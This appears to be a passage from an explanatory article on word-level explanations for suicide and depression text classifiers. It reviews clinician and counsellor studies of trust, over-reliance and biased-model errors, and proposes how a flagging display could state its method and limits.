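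A topic with low separability can also have a large effect on the output. If the topic average is (1, 0.1) and the head multiplies the second number by 10, the topic raises the log-odds by 1, though its separability is only 0.005. Ghanadian and colleagues acknowledge that separability does not establish causal importance, and they propose changing the activations directly as future work. A developer could set a topic's directions to zero, rerun the classifier, and compare the change in output with the change from removing equally strong directions chosen at random.

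The same approach could test for self-given labels, with "the writer names their own diagnosis" as the concept, but pairs of posts are simpler. A developer can write several dozen pairs such as "My depression is back and I can't get out of bed" and "It's back and I can't get out of bed", and compare the classifier's outputs. If the probability drops sharply whenever the name is removed, the model depends on people having already named their condition.

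## Showing word explanations to clinicians and counsellors

A counsellor who opens a flagged message has to decide whether the flag is right and how to respond. Highlighted words are worth showing if they improve those decisions, but studies of mental-health classifiers seldom measure this. More often they measure whether people like an explanation or trust the system, and liking and trust can both increase while decisions get worse.

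### Liking, trusting and deciding

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) separates clinicians' perceived performance from their actual performance. Researchers measure perceived performance by asking clinicians whether explanations would help them diagnose more accurately, and actual performance by comparing clinicians' accuracy before and after AI support. Trust differs from both. A counsellor may find an explanation clear and trust the system less because of it, for example when the highlighted word is "throwaway".

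Some invented figures show how trust and good decisions can come apart. Suppose counsellors who see only a flag accept 90% of the correct flags and 60% of the false alarms. After the service adds highlighted words, they accept 95% and 75%. The effect on their decisions depends on how many of the flags are correct:

| | Correct flags accepted | False alarms accepted | Right decisions per 100 flags, if 80 are correct | Right decisions per 100 flags, if 20 are correct |
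|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only | 90% | 60% | 80 | 50 |
| Flag and highlighted words | 95% | 75% | 81 | 39 |

The extra trust helps a little if most flags are correct, but if most are false alarms, as they would be on a general platform where crises are rare, the same highlighting leads to 11 more wrong decisions per 100 flags. Studies should therefore report separately how often people accept correct and wrong predictions.

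### What counsellors and clinicians prefer

Munz, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-mode explanations for suicide risk detection in online mental health support*, tested explanations on thousands of Hebrew hotline chats and on English Reddit posts. The extractive layer of their voting framework highlights the help-seeker's utterances that contributed most to the prediction. The abstractive layer, based on the language model Llama 3.1, then matches those utterances to psychological categories from a lexicon of suicide risk factors.

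Four methods vote in the extractive layer: SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and an embedding-shift score, which presumably measures how far the text's vector moves when an utterance is missing. In a standard Borda vote, each method ranks the n utterances and gives n − 1 points to the top one, n − 2 to the next and 0 to the last. The utterance with the most points wins. In an invented chat, the votes might be:

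| Utterance | SHAP | LIME | Integrated gradients | Embedding shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I've had enough" | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| "Nobody would miss me" | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| "I can't sleep again" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| "My exam is tomorrow" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

"I've had enough" comes first overall because no method ranks it low, although two methods rank "Nobody would miss me" above it. Using ranks lets us combine methods whose scores have different scales, but it discards the size of the scores, so a narrow lead gets as many points as a large one. The sentence about the exam gets 3 points here because removing an off-topic sentence could move the vector a long way without changing the prediction.

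The combined ranking did better than the baselines on sufficiency, completeness and predictive power. Completeness here probably measures the effect of removing words, much as comprehensiveness does, since Borda points can't add up to a model's output. In a user study, hotline counsellors found the explanations more helpful and easier to understand with the abstractive layer, which didn't increase their cognitive load. The layer also improved agreement with risk factors that experts had marked.

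These results are encouraging for liking and plausibility, but the faithfulness tests apply to the highlighted utterances, not the categories that the counsellors preferred. Llama could correctly label "Nobody would miss me" as a feeling of being a burden even if the classifier had responded only to the word "nobody".

Clinicians who assess psychosis also preferred explanations in larger units than words. Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHiRPE*, trained BERT classifiers to recognise people at high clinical risk of psychosis from 943 interview transcripts. They then showed SHAP explanations in several formats to 28 psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants, who rated how interpretable each was from 1 to 5:

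| Format | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Bar plot of single words | 2.18 |
| Text with coloured tokens | 2.50 |
| Bar plot of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One narrative summary | 4.08 |
| Several narrative summaries | 4.21 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 4.25 |
| Symptom plot with a narrative | 4.32 |

Both word-level formats scored more than a point below every other format. The four formats with sentences scored so close together that another 28 experts could easily rank them differently. Two of the 20 written comments asked for a clearer account of the model's inputs and outputs. This is a reasonable request, because a language model, Mistral, had rewritten the interviews in the third person before BERT classified them, so a SHAP score could belong to a word the patient never used. A second language model, Qwen3, then wrote the narratives.

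A narrative can be just as fluent when the prediction is wrong. With the full procedure, one BERT model flagged about 19% of the healthy people in the test set. The questionnaire measured how clinicians rated the formats, so it can't show whether a fluent narrative would make those false positives harder to reject. Fong and colleagues plan to pilot the display at 24 international sites, where they could test this.

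### How explanations change trust

de Oliveira, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on Trust of Mental Health Professionals*, ran an exploratory experiment with Boamente, a Brazilian system that looks for suicidal ideation in what patients type on their phones. Azevedo (2025), in *Explorando Métodos de Aprendizado Semi-supervisionado e Inteligência Artificial Generativa*, describes how it works. A special keyboard sends the text to a web platform, a model classifies it, and the platform then deletes it. Mental-health professionals see only the classifications, so they can't check a flag by rereading the text.

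The professionals in the experiment were more critical of the predictions when they saw explanations, and trusted the system too much when they didn't. The quality of the explanations and reports of misclassified texts also affected trust. Professional background, knowledge of AI and an educational session had no statistically significant effect, but the study was exploratory, so this is weak evidence that they make no difference.

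This is evidence against the common worry that any explanation makes people more trusting. But being more critical helps only if the added doubt is mainly about wrong predictions. If professionals become equally more doubtful of correct predictions, they will also dismiss more genuine warnings.

Azevedo proposes having language models write Boamente's explanations. Specialists in computing, linguistics and psychology found Llama 3.1's explanations the clearest and most coherent, but a version of Qwen 2.5 was the best classifier. If Boamente used Qwen to classify and Llama to explain, the explanation would come from a model that didn't make the decision. Quoting the patient's words would also reveal text that Boamente now deletes, so privacy may limit how much evidence an explanation can show.

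In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed clinical psychologists at an internet clinic in Odense, Denmark, as they tried a model on synthetic patient records. The model uses questionnaires to estimate the probability of four treatment options (for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobia). It doesn't read free text, so the findings apply to word highlighting only by analogy.

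The psychologists first made sense of the model's output, then considered the risk of relying on it, and finally decided to rely on it under certain conditions. Three features of the display helped them trust it: plots of the model's uncertainty, evidence for and against each prediction, and totals that resembled the scores of familiar clinical questionnaires. They trusted the model only for low-risk tasks, such as screening before an interview, and only with safeguards, such as a separate flag for suicide risk. Clinicians using a suicide classifier would have to trust it to judge that risk itself.

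Users can give an explanation good ratings and still distrust the system. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) turned the output of LIME and other methods into short written arguments. Medical users gave the attribution-based arguments the best overall ratings, but they generally distrusted the system because they weren't told how reliable the explanations were or how uncertain the predictions were.

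Wider reviews report mixed findings. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* covers some studies in which explanations led to too much trust and others in which they led to too little. Trust is sometimes measured poorly, and one study that found increased trust didn't clearly report its number of participants or how it measured trust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found over-reliance or related biases in 10 of 57 studies, but also found clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing an error.

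### When the model is wrong

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether explanations help clinicians resist a faulty model. They gave hospital clinicians in 13 US states nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians were randomly assigned to see the AI's predictions with image-based explanations, and 231 saw predictions alone. Some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased.

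| AI support | Change in diagnostic accuracy from baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model without explanations | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

Jabbour and colleagues concluded that the explanations did not reduce the harm from the biased predictions. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The equivalent for a counsellor would be accepting a flag even though the screen highlights an irrelevant word such as "throwaway".

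*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall to argue that people should verify an AI's outputs instead of relying on explanations. Without the 11.3-point figure for comparison, a reader could easily think the explanations caused the fall. They evidently didn't, but they failed to prevent most of it, which is reason enough to want a way to check the prediction itself.

Counsellors might do better with words than these clinicians did with images, because anyone can reread "I'm not suicidal, just tired" and notice the denial, whereas few hospital clinicians can reinterpret an X-ray from a coloured patch. That advantage would shrink in a long counselling session, where a busy reader would also use the highlighting to choose which parts to read.

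Explanations may add little to clinicians' accuracy even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and highlighted image regions. The last increase was not statistically significant.

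Wrong predictions, by contrast, can have a very large effect. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong. Their confidence did not vary with the AI's accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, to make the system seem credible. A hotline classifier that performs well for its first few weeks could gain counsellors' trust in the same way.

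Explanations can sometimes help people resist such errors. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance, and others in which they increased reliance whether or not the AI was right. A fair test for suicide and depression classifiers would have counsellors make real decisions about chats that include known false positives and false negatives. One group would see only the model's output, another the output with its word scores, and a third the output with randomly highlighted words. If random highlighting persuades counsellors as much as the real scores do, then the effect comes from the highlighting itself rather than the information in the scores.

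### Evidence phrases and risk factors as outputs

Some developers train models to produce supporting phrases as part of the output, instead of computing word scores afterwards. In the IEEE BigData 2026 challenge, the competition with the four risk levels, entrants worked with 1,635 labelled posts by 153 authors. For each post, they had to predict the risk level, the phrases that justify it, and which of 24 psychosocial factors the post shows. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Risk Prediction* that 19 of these factors raise risk and five are protective.

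The best of 53 teams reached a combined score of 0.7951 out of 1. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* came third with 0.7781. The scores for the three parts of the task show which was hardest:

| Entry | Risk level | Evidence phrases | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* | 0.820 | 0.795 | 0.705 |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.809 | 0.761 | 0.556 |

The rows cannot be compared fairly, because Hu and colleagues' figures come from their own splits of the labelled posts. For evidence phrases, they split the data by post rather than by author, so similar posts by one person could appear in both the training and test sets.

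A good evidence score shows plausibility, meaning that the phrases match those that annotators marked. It doesn't show whether the phrases influenced the predicted risk level. In Hu and colleagues' system, one group of networks grades the post and a separate network picks the phrases. In *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?*, the models that mark evidence receive the predicted risk level, so they pick phrases after the system has made its decision. Either system could match the annotators perfectly while its risk classifier relied on the length of the post. A test of faithfulness would remove the phrases and compare the change in the risk classifier's output with the change from removing random phrases of the same length.

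It is also uncertain which phrases should count as correct. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* reports that giving a model the written definition of each factor raised its factor score from 0.380 to 0.617. The same approach failed for evidence, scoring 0.483, while a model trained on the annotators' markings scored 0.779. The annotators' manual defines factors such as hopelessness, but not which words justify a risk level. The trained model may therefore have scored higher partly because it learned the annotators' habits, such as how much of a sentence they usually marked.

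Rules that make the outputs look consistent can hide errors. Hu and colleagues' system shows no evidence for posts it grades as Indicator, the lowest level. In cross-validation, it gave that grade to 37 posts that annotators had placed at a higher level. For each one, a moderator would see a low grade and no evidence, with nothing to suggest a mistake. Before testing the phrases, the researchers removed 23 Indicator posts in which annotators had marked evidence, so the test left out posts that contradict the rule. The system also looks for phrases only around words related to suicide, so it may find none in "Nobody will have to worry about me much longer".

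Evidence phrases still have an advantage over word scores, because a reader can check them without knowing anything about the model. If a display pairs "feels like a burden" with "everyone would manage better without me", a counsellor can compare the two and disagree with the match. A suitable heading would be "Passages to check", since "Reasons for this flag" implies something about the classifier that the evidence score doesn't support. Summaries of a model's reasons have the same problem. In *Timelines Over Tokens*, Tekale (2026) had three clinicians rate such summaries and reports 84% majority agreement, a result about how plausible the summaries are.

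### What a display should state

A display should name the target class and the method, give test results, and make clear that a word score is not a clinical sign. For the made-up classifier and "I'm not suicidal, just tired", it could use this wording (the test results are invented):

| Item | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| Target class | Red words raised the score for "suicidal". Blue words lowered it. |
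| Output | The score is 0.73. The system flags messages above 0.50. |
| Method | Shapley values, compared with the same message with every word masked. |
| Effect of edits | Without "not", the score would be 0.98. Without "suicidal", it would be 0.27. |
| Test of the highlighting | Removing the top three words lowered the score by 0.30 on average. Removing three random words lowered it by 0.08. |
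| Test of the flags | In this service, 40 of every 100 flags were false alarms. |
| Limits | A coloured word is not a clinical sign. A message with no coloured words may still be urgent. Read the whole message. |

A counsellor in a live chat can't study all of this, so the main screen should show the target class, the false-alarm figure and the limits. The rest can go behind a link for supervisors and developers. The false-alarm figure should be calculated from the service's own messages. The screen should show 0.73 as a score, not as a 73% chance of suicide, because the classifier doesn't estimate that chance.

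Blue words should be as visible as red ones, because the Danish psychologists valued evidence on both sides and a denial may be the quickest way to spot a false positive. The ratings in *CHiRPE* support highlighting whole sentences first and showing word scores on request. The service should score each sentence by removing it from the message and measuring how the output changes, so that the highlighting still shows what affected the classifier.

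Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study followed models with visible faults, so printing a warning doesn't ensure that people act on it. Before using a display, a service should test it with counsellors on messages that the classifier is known to get wrong. A good example is the invented post "I've found my dog a good home. Nobody will have to worry about me much longer." The made-up classifier gives it a score of 0.12 and colours none of its words, and a counsellor who is reassured by the lack of colour will miss the risk too.
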